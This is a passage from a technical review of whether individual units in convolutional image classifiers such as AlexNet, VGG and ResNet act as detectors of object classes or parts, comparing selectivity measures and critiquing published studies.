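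The results for one unit in fc6 vary with the threshold. Its index is 0.92 and its precision is 0.98, because 59 of the 60 images that excite it most are Monarchs. But those 59 are only 5% of the Monarchs in the set. The others are spread across the unit's whole range of responses, with a mean of 39 against a maximum of 95, and 72 of them do not excite it at all. The unit's informedness peaks at 0.82, but at that threshold nearly all the images that excite it show something other than Monarchs.

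One of the team, Jeffrey Bowers, had earlier found localist units for letters and words in recurrent networks, which process a sequence and carry information from one step to the next. Those networks had to hold several words in memory at once, and Bowers argued that separate units keep the words from blending together. AlexNet identifies one image at a time, so it doesn't have to keep several items separate. But the recurrent networks were also very small, and Gale and colleagues accept that size could explain the difference.

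### Asking people about synthetic images

Activation maximisation studies a unit using a generated image instead of photographs. A second network generates the image, and an algorithm adjusts that network's input, here for 200 steps, to make the unit respond more strongly while keeping the image realistic. If the result looks like a lighthouse, the unit may seem to be a lighthouse detector.

Gale and colleagues made 100 such images per unit and showed them as a panel to five or six people, who had to say whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common. They used panels for 256 conv5 units, 2,048 fc6 units and 995 units of the output layer:

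| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of those units, the name given matches the class of the strongest photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of those units, the name given matches the class preferred by the index | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The output layer is a useful check because each of its units stands for a known class, and people nearly always named that class when they saw an object. In conv5, only about 11 units had recognisable images, so the percentages in the last two rows of that column are rough.

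Everyone who judged the synthetic images for one of these conv5 units saw dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its highest mean response was to computer monitors. That could happen if the unit responds strongly to a few dogs in each breed and moderately to most monitors. Judgments of synthetic images reflect the unit's peak response, while the index describes an average, so the two measures can disagree even about which class the unit is selective for. Neither measure shows how many photographs of other things activate the unit.

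### Three published bus detectors

AlexNet was already old in 2020, so Gale and colleagues also tested units in newer networks that other researchers had identified as object detectors using network dissection. This method compares a unit's feature map with pixel-by-pixel labels in the Broden images. It divides the area where the map and a label overlap by the total area they cover together, and counts the unit as a detector if the result exceeds 0.04. Gale and colleagues took the highest-scoring unit for "bus" in each of three networks and measured its responses to ImageNet photographs, where school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses are separate classes.

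| Network and training data | Mean response to buses | Mean response to other images | Index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, Places | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

All three units respond more to buses than to other things on average, but none reaches the 0.75 precision that Zhou and colleagues required. The 60 images that activate the first unit most strongly include no buses.

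They conclude from these results and those for AlexNet that deep convolutional networks for image classification do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The evidence is strong for AlexNet's classes, but for newer networks it comes mainly from a few units for one kind of object. Two of the three units in the table come from networks trained to recognise scenes. The test also used different images from those used to label the units.

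### Evidence without detection

A unit can be a bad detector and still be informative. When the rare-firing unit fires, the probability that the image belongs to its class rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11. If a second unit with the same rates also fires, and the two fire independently both within the class and outside it, the probability rises to 91%. Later layers combine hundreds of units, so no single unit has to be reliable on its own. This is consistent with Gale and colleagues' description of the fc6 unit as responding to unknown features that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes.

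A comparison by Lado and Dobs gives the argument some experimental support. They used a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects, and looked for face-selective responses with d′, two statistical tests and an index of the same form as the class selectivity index. At single positions in the feature maps, the index flagged up to 20% of responses as face-selective and the other three measures at most 3%. For whole channels, d′ flagged the most, up to 35%. They then took 96 channels chosen by each measure and trained a simple classifier on those channels alone to tell 100 people's faces apart. Accuracy was about the same for all four measures, even though they differed on which channels were selective. One would also expect similar accuracy if most channels in that layer carried information about identity, selective or not, so the result is weak evidence about whether selectivity made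 the channels useful.

Gale and colleagues admit that how much a unit must do to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. Under the strictest standard, only a grandmother cell qualifies. Under a more moderate one they describe, a unit is a detector if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that its hit rate and precision both exceed one half. None of their summary measures tests this directly. Recall at 95% precision requires far higher precision, while the threshold that maximizes informedness tends to give far lower precision.

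The grandmother-cell standard is too strict for a unit that responds to a part. Suppose a unit detects a butterfly's open wings perfectly, but only 60% of the photographs of that species show the wings open. Its precision is 1 and its hit rate is 0.6, so it fails as a localist unit but passes the moderate standard. If four equally common classes have wheels, a perfect wheel unit has a precision of at most 0.25 for any one of them, so it fails even the moderate standard.

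However, hidden parts cannot explain most of the AlexNet results. They cause misses, whereas the Monarch units' main problem at their best thresholds is that they respond to too many other images. Shared parts or patterns could cause these responses, but testing this would require part labels. ImageNet's narrow classes also put conv5 units in particular at a disadvantage, since a unit for dogs in general would score poorly on each of the 120 breeds. The evidence against single units that detect AlexNet's output classes is therefore much stronger than the evidence against units that detect parts or broad kinds of object.

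### Checking the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked which measures can tell a correct description of a unit from one that is too narrow or too broad. They illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the first three. "Animal" describes it with perfect precision, since everything that excites the unit is an animal. "Dog" describes it with a perfect hit rate, since the unit responds to every dog. Only a measure that takes account of both errors singles out "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's response, so they call the first quantity recall and the second precision, the reverse of the usage here.)

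Their two tests apply this idea to labels. The missing labels test removes the concept's label from a random half of the images that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test gives the label to random other images until twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad. If the original concept described the unit well, the score should fall in both tests. A measure passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in each test. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units whose responses match a concept exactly.

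For real units, the score fell in these shares of cases:

| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Informedness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| Difference between the two mean responses | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
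| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, so it is low if either is low. Intersection over union, the overlap measure from network dissection, always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1. Average precision is borderline because it fails for simulated units when the concept covers half of all images. Cosine similarity also passed, as did the area under a precision-recall curve that uses the concept to predict the unit.

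Most failures come from rare concepts. When a concept covers 0.1% of the images, as each class does in a set of 1,000 equal classes, removing half the labels lowers a simulated unit's rescaled informedness by only 0.0002 but its F1-score by a third. Informedness barely changes because the unit now seems to respond to only a few images outside the concept, compared with the thousands that do not excite it. Gale and colleagues recommend signal-detection measures over precision and the index, and these results support this recommendation only if a study also reports precision at the same threshold.

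Oikarinen and colleagues did not test the class selectivity index, but its results for a simulated unit can be calculated from the formula. Suppose the unit responds with 1 to every image of a concept and 0 to everything else. Doubling the labels at random halves the mean response inside the concept and leaves the mean outside it at 0. The index therefore stays at 1 and fails this test completely, although its numerator, the difference between the means, passes. If the concept covers 0.1% of the images, removing half the labels lowers the index from 1 to 0.999. This is a fall of 0.0005 when the index's range of −1 to 1 is rescaled to 0 to 1, so the index fails the other test as well.

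They also tested the measures on units whose function they knew, mainly output units, and checked how reliably each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, F1 and intersection over union at 0.81, and precision at 0.67. Cosine similarity has a serious flaw. Adding 1 to every response in one network reduced its score from 0.90 to 0.04, although the next layer could cancel such a shift and leave the network unaffected. Units in hidden layers may behave differently from output units. Passing the two label tests is only a minimum requirement for a measure.

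The measures that pass require more labels. Precision on the strongest 60 images requires someone to look at only those 60, whereas F1 and correlation require labels for the whole set. Those labels already exist for ImageNet's own classes, but someone has to add them for parts.

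## How closely mid-level units track object classes

Researchers have measured class selectivity unit by unit in only a few trained networks, mostly AlexNet and its close relatives. Selectivity rises with depth in all of them, but a typical mid-level unit is still far from being a "grandmother cell" that responds to only one class. The figures are otherwise hard to compare because almost every team used its own measure and several published their results only as charts.

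### Selectivity by depth

Rafegas and colleagues give the clearest layer-by-layer figures on class selectivity. They ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through VGG-M, whose five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 units. They scored each unit by the number of classes among the 100 images that activate it most. For a unit whose response did not depend on class, those images would come from about 95 classes, giving a score of about 0.05.

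They report no class selectivity in the shallow layers, apart from one conv2 unit that responds to digital clocks. In conv3, about 5% of the units are fairly selective and a few score close to 1. In conv5, more than half score above 0.6, meaning each unit's 100 images come from 40 classes or fewer. A fifth of the conv5 units respond to fewer than 20 classes. Two sister networks, VGG-F and VGG-S, gave similar results. Colour selectivity fell with depth, from 40% of the units in conv1 to about 20% in the deeper layers.

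These scores describe only each unit's strongest activations, since 100 images are less than 0.01% of the set. They also understate how well some units track broad categories such as dogs.

Agrawal and colleagues found the same trend in AlexNet with a different measure and different images. They computed label entropy over all thresholds on PASCAL's object boxes, and selectivity increased from the first layer to the seventh, fc7. Whole layers also carried more information about class as depth increased. Linear classifiers trained on one layer's responses to whole PASCAL images reached a mean average precision over the 20 classes of 24.4% for conv1, 50.5% for conv3, 65.6% for conv5 and 74.3% for fc7.

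Fine-tuning on PASCAL mainly changed the fully connected layers. For the most selective tenth of units, the area under the plain entropy curve fell by 6.5% in fc6 and 5.2% in fc7, but barely changed in conv5. With weighted entropy, the drop in fc7 was 20.6%, more than three times as large as in conv5. Agrawal and colleagues then tested whether the convolutional layers needed to change. Fine-tuning the whole network for object detection gave a mean average precision of 54.1%, and fine-tuning only the fully connected layers gave 53.3%. With about three times as many labelled boxes, the gap widened, with scores of 59.2% and 56.0%. The convolutional features that AlexNet had learned from ImageNet therefore worked nearly as well for detecting PASCAL's classes as fine-tuned ones.

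*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* tests where in a network the training task begins to affect which images produce the strongest responses. Zhou and colleagues trained one AlexNet on ImageNet's objects and another on the scenes in Places. They ran about 200,000 photographs through both, half of objects and half of scenes, and listed the 100 images that produced the highest total response in each layer. At pool2, object photographs made up 55% of the list for the ImageNet network and 47% for the Places network. The two networks began to differ clearly at conv4, and at fc7 the shares were 78% and 24%.

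In ResNet-50, the way class selectivity varies with depth changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* measures the average class selectivity index in each of the network's four stages as it trains on ImageNet. The index rises sharply in every stage during the first epoch, which is one pass through the training images. Over the next three to five epochs, it falls in the first three stages but stays high in the last. A fully trained ResNet-50 is therefore most selective in its last stage, and its earlier stages are less selective than they were near the start of training.

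A unit with a high index can still be a poor detector, so these results support the ordering of the stages but do not show that units in the last stage detect classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that a unit that carries some information about many classes scores low, so a low index does not mean that a unit is uninformative.

### Single filters and the PASCAL classes

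Agrawal and colleagues also looked for grandmother cells directly. For each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's conv5, they reduced the pooled 6 by 6 map to its largest value, which gave one response per object box. They then ranked the boxes by each filter's response and computed the average precision for telling each of PASCAL's 20 classes from the other 19, which would be high for a grandmother-like filter.

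Reducing each map to its largest value loses little information about class. In a separate test on whole PASCAL images, a classifier that used all the conv5 filters had a mean average precision of 65.6% with the full maps and 62.5% with only the largest values. Keeping the whole map but replacing every positive response with 1 gave 60.8%. Which filters fire therefore matters more for classification than where or how strongly they fire. Location matters much more for detection, where keeping only the largest value lowered the score from 47.6% to 25.4%.

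For each class, Agrawal and colleagues plotted precision against recall for the five best filters. They found grandmother-like filters for only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat. For most of the others, precision dropped sharply even at modest recall. The best filter for such a class reliably picks out some of its members but does not separate the rest from other objects.

People account for more than a third of PASCAL's labelled boxes, so even a filter that responded at random would have an average precision of about 0.36 for people. The other nineteen classes average about 3% of the boxes each, so a good filter for cats or bicycles is much more impressive than a good filter for people. The person filter is still interesting because the network was trained on ImageNet, where people appear in many photographs but almost none of the 1,000 classes are for people. A filter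 can evidently come to track a kind of object that the network was not trained to classify.

PASCAL is also an easier test than ImageNet because its classes are broader and a filter's preferred class has only nineteen alternatives. This helps explain why Agrawal and colleagues found a few grandmother-like filters in conv5, while Gale and colleagues found no localist units.

### How many filters a class needs

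If no single filter identifies a class, the next question is how many it takes. For each class, Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all 256 conv5 filters and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on the top filter alone, the top two, the top three and so on, and noted when the average precision reached 50% and 90% of the score with all 256. The results before fine-tuning fall into four groups:

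| Classes | Filters for 50% of the full score | Filters for 90% of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Person, cat, TV monitor | 1–2 | 15–25 |
| Car, dog, bicycle, bottle, chair | 2–10 | 30–35 |
| Airplane, bus, motorbike, horse, potted plant, train, sheep | 3–20 | 40–50 |
| Bird, boat, dining table, cow, sofa | 15–25 | 80–100 |

The median class needed 10 filters to reach half of the full score and 40 to reach 90% of it. Fine-tuning lowered these medians to 5 and 35. The larger numbers are approximate, because the tests went from 50 filters to 80 and then to 100. They are also upper limits, because choosing filters by weight may not find the smallest sufficient set.

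Half of the full score is especially easy to reach for the person class. It is at most 0.5, since the full score cannot exceed 1, and a random filter already scores about 0.36. The 90% column is the better guide. Even the person class needed 15 filters to reach 90% of the full score, so the other filters add a good deal to its best one.

A large weight can also be negative. A filter that responds to horses could rank high for cows because its response is evidence against a cow. Some of the filters counted for a class may therefore not respond to it at all, so the table measures how many filters are useful for recognising the class rather than how many are selective for it.

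In fc7, one to three units were usually enough to reach half of the full score, even before fine-tuning. Reaching 90% took a median of 36 units, hardly fewer than in conv5, although fc7 has 4,096 units. Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference here. Afterwards, a single unit was enough for half of the full score in 18 of the 20 classes, and the median for 90% fell to about 8, though sofas still needed 40. Training on a set of classes can thus produce units that track those classes fairly closely, but mostly in the layers just below the output.

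Agrawal and colleagues offer further evidence for a distributed code, but it is less informative than it sounds. They listed the 50 conv5 filters with the largest weights for each of 20 classes and found little overlap between the lists, although related classes shared more. Two random lists of 50 from the 256 filters would share 19.5% of their filters on average. The 20 lists have 1,000 places in total, so the average filter appears on about four lists. Even if the filters were spread as evenly as possible, the average overlap would still be about 15%, so it could not have been far below chance. Low overlap would also be consistent with the opposite view, that each class has its own small set of dedicated filters.

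### Several units for one object

Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to name the common theme in each unit's 60 strongest images, without giving them a list of classes to choose from. The workers also said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a part, an object or something else. Each set also contained three images that did not excite the unit, and workers had to reject these before they could submit an answer. In every layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

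Many objects had more than one unit that detected them. In pool5 of the network trained on Places, 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size or activity of the figures they detected. In pool5 of the ImageNet network, 15 units detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs.

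One possible explanation for the low hit rates of single units on whole classes is that each unit tracks a subtype that the dataset does not label. Several such units together may cover the class well.

The number of units that detect an object depends partly on how common the object is. Zhou and colleagues counted objects in 8,220 fully labelled photographs from the SUN database, which cover the same 205 scene categories as Places. How often an object appeared correlated with the number of pool5 units that detect it at 0.54. They also identified the object that is the best clue to each scene category. The number of categories for which an object is the best clue correlated more strongly with its number of units, at 0.84.

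An object's usefulness therefore predicts its number of units better than its frequency does. But the correlations rest on only about 40 photographs per scene category, and a few objects with many units, such as buildings, could account for much of either correlation. Zhou and colleagues also removed labelled objects from bedroom photographs one at a time, each time choosing the one that mattered least to the network's score, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of cases.

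In the same layer, 115 units (45%) did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may respond to textures or parts, or that the network had not finished learning.

### Units ranked by their weight in the classifier

In AlexNet, the fully connected layers make it hard to trace how a convolutional unit affects the score of a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed them. Their modified AlexNet adds up each feature map of its last convolutional layer and passes the totals straight to the output. The score for class c is then

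S(c) = Σₖ w(k, c) × F(k)

where F(k) is the total response of unit k over its map and w(k, c) is the weight that connects the unit to the class. They ranked the units for each class by this weight and called the top ones class-specific units.

The top units for the Lakeland terrier respond to dog faces and body fur. Those for living rooms respond to sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for classrooms respond to blackboards, chairs and tables. Zhou and colleagues show the top three units for three classes in each of two networks, but give no counts. They infer that the network works like a bag of words, recognising a class by which of these visual "words" are present.

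The term "class-specific" is misleading here, because a dog-face unit could have a large weight for every breed of terrier without being selective for any one of them. The weight also doesn't reflect how often the unit fires. A unit with a large weight that rarely responds to terriers adds little to their average score, so the weight multiplied by the unit's mean response to the class would be a better measure of its contribution. These units also come from layers that Zhou and colleagues added on top of conv5, next to the output, where one would expect class information to be strongest.

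### The airplane unit

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 scene categories, none of which is "airplane". The closest categories are airfields, runways, hangars, airport terminals and landing decks, and photographs of these do not always contain a plane. But unit 150, one of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, responds strongly to airplanes. Its intersection over union with the outlines of airplanes is 9.0%, above the 4% that network dissection requires.

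Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. They classified a photograph as showing an airplane if the unit's highest response exceeded 23.4. This separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, airliner and warplane, from all other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it. It is 50% for a unit that responds at random, and 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. It doesn't account for how common airplanes are. ImageNet's validation set has 100 photographs from the two airplane classes and 49,900 from the other classes. If both rates are 85.6%, the unit flags about 86 airplanes and 7,200 other photographs, so only about 1% of its responses are correct. A unit that flagged 71% of the airplanes and nothing else would have the same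 balanced accuracy, but all of its responses would be correct.

The unit's balanced accuracy also cannot show what in the photograph excites it. Pictures of airliners tend to contain sky or runways, and a unit that responded to either would partly pass the test. The unit's overlap with airplane outlines makes it less likely that the background explains the whole result. The unit is also a chosen example, and its balanced accuracy does not measure how well the other 511 units track object classes. Across the whole layer, Bau and colleagues found units that matched 51 object classes, compared with 28 two layers earlier, so object detection in this network also increases towards the end.

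### Results from newer networks

A late unit in ResNet-50 may follow several classes rather than one. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) took the 50 patches that most excited each channel in the last two stages and used CLIP to sort them into two to five groups. Their polysemanticity index is high if the groups are well separated, match different class labels and are easy to name. It was substantially higher in the last stage than in the one before. A channel that responds to a single class scores low because all its groups have the same label, so the result points to channels that each combine a few distinct classes.

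The method has two weaknesses. Gupta and Kumar compare how well the groups separate in the data and in randomly rotated copies, but rotation does not change the distances between patches, so this step, as described, cannot distinguish real groups from accidental ones. The patches also match the receptive field, which in the last stage grows wider than the image. CLIP may group nearly whole photographs by class more easily than smaller patches, whatever the channel responds to.

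Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, correlated ResNet-50's channels with each ImageNet class over all 50,000 validation images. Correlation reflects both misses and false alarms. Their main finding is that weighted groups of channels track classes better than single channels do, though they show the single-channel results only in charts. They count the groups whose correlation with some class exceeds 0.2, which is a modest threshold. For an on-off unit and a class as rare as those in ImageNet, correlation is roughly the square root of precision times hit rate, so a unit with 20% for both would have a correlation of about 0.2.

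There seems to be no published unit-by-unit count of class selectivity for ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) comes closest, but it tests whole layers. When a classifier for one class was trained separately on each layer, its accuracy reached 100% early in the network, dropped to 50% for a few layers and then repeatedly jumped back up. So class information in ConvNeXt may not rise steadily with depth as it does in AlexNet.

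Selectivity may depend on model size as well as depth. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied vision transformers, which are not convolutional, with up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, units with close counterparts in other models became more selective but made up a smaller share of the total. The other units remained less selective.

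### How strong the tracking is

Depth has the clearest effect on how closely units track object classes. Hardly any unit tracks a class before conv3, but by conv5, the strongest responses of about half of VGG-M's units each come from at most 4% of ImageNet's classes. These units are much more selective than chance, though still far from responding to one class each. Units that closely track a single class are found mostly in the layers next to the output, and in AlexNet they became common there only after the network was fine-tuned on those classes.

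Units also track some classes much more closely than others. AlexNet has individual conv5 filters that detect bicycles, people, cars or cats reasonably well, but birds, boats, tables, cows and sofas each need dozens of filters. Cows may be hard to detect because they look like horses and sheep, and sofas because they look like chairs, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test what makes a class difficult.

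Differences between networks are the least certain. The training data clearly influence which objects get units, since the same design produced many dog units when trained on ImageNet and many building units when trained on Places. No study seems to have applied one count to every unit in both AlexNet and a newer network such as a ResNet or a ConvNeXt, so it is unknown whether the newer networks' units track classes more closely. Repeating the count by Rafegas and colleagues would be an easy way to find out, since it needs only ImageNet's own labels.

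## Whether units detect semantic parts

Testing whether a unit responds to a part requires images with labelled parts. The answer depends on which parts the researcher has labelled, how large they are and how closely a response has to match them.

### Parts and discriminative patches

In *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection*, Gonzalez-Garcia (2017) distinguishes two meanings of "part" in computer vision. Some researchers use the word for any image patch that helps to identify a class, while others use it only for regions that people can interpret and name, such as an arm or a head. The patches that Singh and colleagues collected are parts only in the looser sense.

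Semantic parts and discriminative patches overlap. A beak, for example, is a semantic part and an almost certain sign of a bird. The bottom of a bicycle wheel with a strip of road beneath it may be just as good a sign of a bicycle, but it has no name. A horse's ear has a name, but it is small and looks much like other animals' ears. Training changes a unit only according to its effect on the network's output, so one would expect units to respond to discriminative patches, and to semantic parts mainly where they are discriminative.

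### What a perfect part detector would look like

Suppose an image set has 100 photographs each of bicycles, motorbikes, cars, buses and trains. Wheels are visible in 90 of the bicycle photographs, 90 of the motorbikes, 75 of the cars, 45 of the buses and none of the trains. A perfect wheel unit fires on exactly these 300 photographs, so its occurrence distribution is 30%, 30%, 25%, 15% and 0%. The entropy is 1.95 bits out of a possible 2.32 and the purity is only 0.30, so the unit is barely selective by a class count.

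A perfect chimney unit fires only on trains, so its entropy is 0 and its purity is 1. Its hit rate may be low because many trains have no chimney. Both units are near opposite ends of the class selectivity scale, although both are perfect part detectors.

An occurrence distribution cannot show that a unit detects a part, because units that respond to background, like the sky unit, can have the same distribution. A unit that responds to tarmac, for example, could have much the same distribution as the wheel unit.

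It can show that a unit is not a perfect detector of a particular part. If v(c) is the fraction of class c's images in which the part is visible, a perfect detector's share for that class is

q(c) = v(c) / Σₖ v(k)

In the example, a general wheel detector would be expected to have 25% of its responses on cars. A unit with 80% is far from that, but it could still detect car wheels in particular.

The expected shares also depend on how people take photographs. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) point out in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* that car wheels are often visible in PASCAL VOC, while bus wheels are often hidden. A unit that detected wheels perfectly would therefore appear to be more selective for cars than for buses.

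### AlexNet's units against labelled parts

That study, published in its final form in 2018, contains the most detailed test of whether a classifier's units detect parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used an AlexNet that Girshick and colleagues had trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to detect PASCAL objects. They took their labels from PASCAL-Part, merged overly fine ones such as "front-left wheel" and "back-left wheel", and dropped parts that were tiny or had too few examples. This left 105 parts of 16 object classes, with a cow's head and a horse's head counted as separate parts.

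The test for each part used only images of that part's object class, cropped to the object's bounding box plus a small margin. A unit's responses to horses therefore have no effect on its score for cow heads. The test measures only where on the object a unit responds, which a class count ignores.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Treat every local maximum in the unit's feature map as a detection, however weak, and use the response as its score.
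2. Convert the receptive field into a box that fits the part. A regression predicts the centre, width and height of the box from the location of the maximum and the 3 by 3 block of responses around it. Each pair of unit and part has its own regression.
3. Remove duplicates, and count a detection as correct if its intersection over union with a labelled example of the part is at least 0.4. Two boxes of equal size must share 57% of their area to reach this.
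4. Compute the average precision over all the detections.

The regression raised the mean average precision of the best conv5 unit for each part from 6.1% to 19.0%. A conv5 receptive field covers most of the object, so without this adjustment it rarely fits a small part.

One unit may respond to only some of a part's appearances, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for groups of units whose pooled detections detect the part well. There are too many possible groups to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It started from 200 random groups of about five units each, scored each group by its average precision, and recombined and altered the better ones over 100 generations. The resulting groups averaged 19 units and raised the mean average precision to 24.2%.

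Taking the same number of individually best units gave 18.8%, because the best units often detect the same version of a part. Using all 256 units gave 9.2%, because most of them add false detections.

The study says a part "emerges" if the best group of units in conv5 detects it with an average precision above 30%. Only 34 of the 105 parts meet this threshold. However, 71 parts have a group that finds more than half of their examples, regardless of false detections. So for many parts, some group of units responds to most of the examples but also to much else.

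The results for individual parts vary widely:

| Part | Best conv1 unit | Best conv5 unit | Best conv5 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0% | 81.0% | 87.3% |
| Cow torso | 43.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| Horse torso | 48.7% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2% | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Cat head | 16.8% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Person's head | 6.6% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Horse leg | 6.3% | 23.4% | 33.0% |
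| Cat ear | 1.9% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Airplane engine | 2.1% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Horse ear | 0.9% | 6.1% | 6.6% |

The results in the conv1 column cast doubt on the scores for some of the 34 parts. A conv1 unit covers too small a patch to recognise a bottle's body, but it scores 73.0% on that part because the image is already cropped to the bottle and the regression can turn a response near the middle into a box that covers most of the bottle. Without the regression, conv1 units score zero on such parts. A high score for a torso or a bottle body is therefore weak evidence that any unit detects it.

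The evidence is much stronger for heads and wheels, where conv5 scores far higher than conv1. For people's heads, a single conv5 unit does as well as any group the algorithm found. That unit is one of the closest things in this network to a detector for one small part.

Average precision generally increases with a part's size relative to its object, with a correlation of 0.7. The main exceptions are people's heads and the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes, which cover only about a fifth of the object but have an average precision of around 60%.

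Some units chosen for one class's part also detect the equivalent part in other classes, such as the wheels of both cars and bicycles. These are real cases of the wheel unit in the example, and counting the classes they respond to would not show that those classes share a part.

### Ten images for every unit and class

PASCAL-Part omits many parts, such as a car's door handles, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people what the units respond to. For each of the 256 conv5 units and each of the 16 classes, an annotator saw the ten objects of that class that the unit responded to most strongly, with each image darkened except where the unit was active. If the annotator judged that the bright areas covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten images, they named it and classified it as a semantic part, background or something else.

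Two expert annotators split the 4,096 questions. They gave the same type of answer to 79% of the questions that both saw.

On average, 7% of the units matched a semantic part of a given class, 3% matched background such as grass or road, and 10% matched something else. The last group included colours and textures, fragments of parts, several parts together, and regions that include both a part and its background. In most of the remaining cases, annotators found no common theme.

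The 7% is an average over classes, not the share of AlexNet's units that detect parts. It comes to 18 units per class, or about 288 matches between a unit and a class. The average would be about 6% if every unit detected a part in exactly one class, and 7% if the same 18 units detected parts in all the classes and the others never did. So the 7% doesn't show how many of the units detect parts.

The question also puts specialised units at a disadvantage. A unit that responds strongly to cats' ears and hardly at all to anything else still has ten top-ranked bus images, and the annotators will probably see nothing in common among them. Zhou and colleagues instead judged each unit once, by the 60 images from any class that activated it most, and found a common theme for about 60% of units. This difference in design may explain much of the gap between their figure and the 7%.

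One unit responds to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats. Counting the classes it responds to would not identify these parts, and someone who tested it only on cars would conclude that it detects wheels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to some higher-order pattern that people do not notice. That pattern could be a support touching the ground, since all three parts do this at the bottom of the object, but the unit could also be polysemantic.

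More parts had a matching unit in people's judgements than in the detection test. People found at least one matching unit for 59 of the 105 labelled parts and for nearly 30 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label, including bicycle spokes, car grilles and bottle necks. This is partly because judging ten strong responses per class is an easier test than average precision over the whole set.

Of the 34 parts that passed the detection test, 24 also had a match in the human judgements. The other ten were four animal torsos, four sides of vehicles, the stern of an airplane and the body of a bottle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say the torsos had no match because people prefer narrower names, such as "back" or "belly". But most of the ten are large regions, where the regression helps most, so some may never have had a real detector.

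### Parts and the units that affect a class's score

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then measured how much each unit contributes to recognizing each class. They set the unit's feature map to zero and recorded the average fall in the class's score over all images of the class. They call a unit discriminative for a class if this fall exceeds two standard deviations of the falls for all 256 units.

On average, nine units per class meet this criterion. This count is not very informative, because a normal distribution centred on zero would put about six of 256 units above two standard deviations. The effect of removing the units is more informative. With the whole network, the average score for the correct class was 69.2. Removing the nine or so discriminative units lowered it by 48.6 points. Removing all the others, about 247 units, had a smaller effect but still lowered it by 28.8, so the network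 clearly uses them too.

Human annotators judged that 40% of the discriminative units match a semantic part of the class, compared with 7% of all units. Another 30% match fragments, combinations of parts or other things, 4% match background, and 18% match nothing the annotators could identify. For cats, the most discriminative units mostly respond to parts of the head, while for horses they respond more to the body and legs. One discriminative unit for birds responds to the wing and tail together.

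The rise from 7% to 40% suggests that the units AlexNet relies on are disproportionately part-like. But a unit has to respond to a class to pass either test. If it hardly fires on buses, removing it will not affect the score for buses, and the ten buses that activate it most will probably have nothing in common. Some of the rise therefore comes from the difference between units that respond to the class and units that don't. It would be fairer to compare the units AlexNet relies on with other units that respond equally strongly to the same class.

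Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out one part of an object at a time and measured how far the class's score fell. Doors and wheels matter most for cars, for example, and windows for buses. The drop in score correlates at 0.65 with the average precision that AlexNet's units achieve for the part. The researchers take this as confirmation that the network learns discriminative parts more than others.

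However, large parts do better on both measures. Size correlates at 0.87 with the fall in score and at 0.7 with average precision. The standard formula for holding a third variable constant gives

(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.70) / √[(1 − 0.87²) × (1 − 0.70²)] ≈ 0.12

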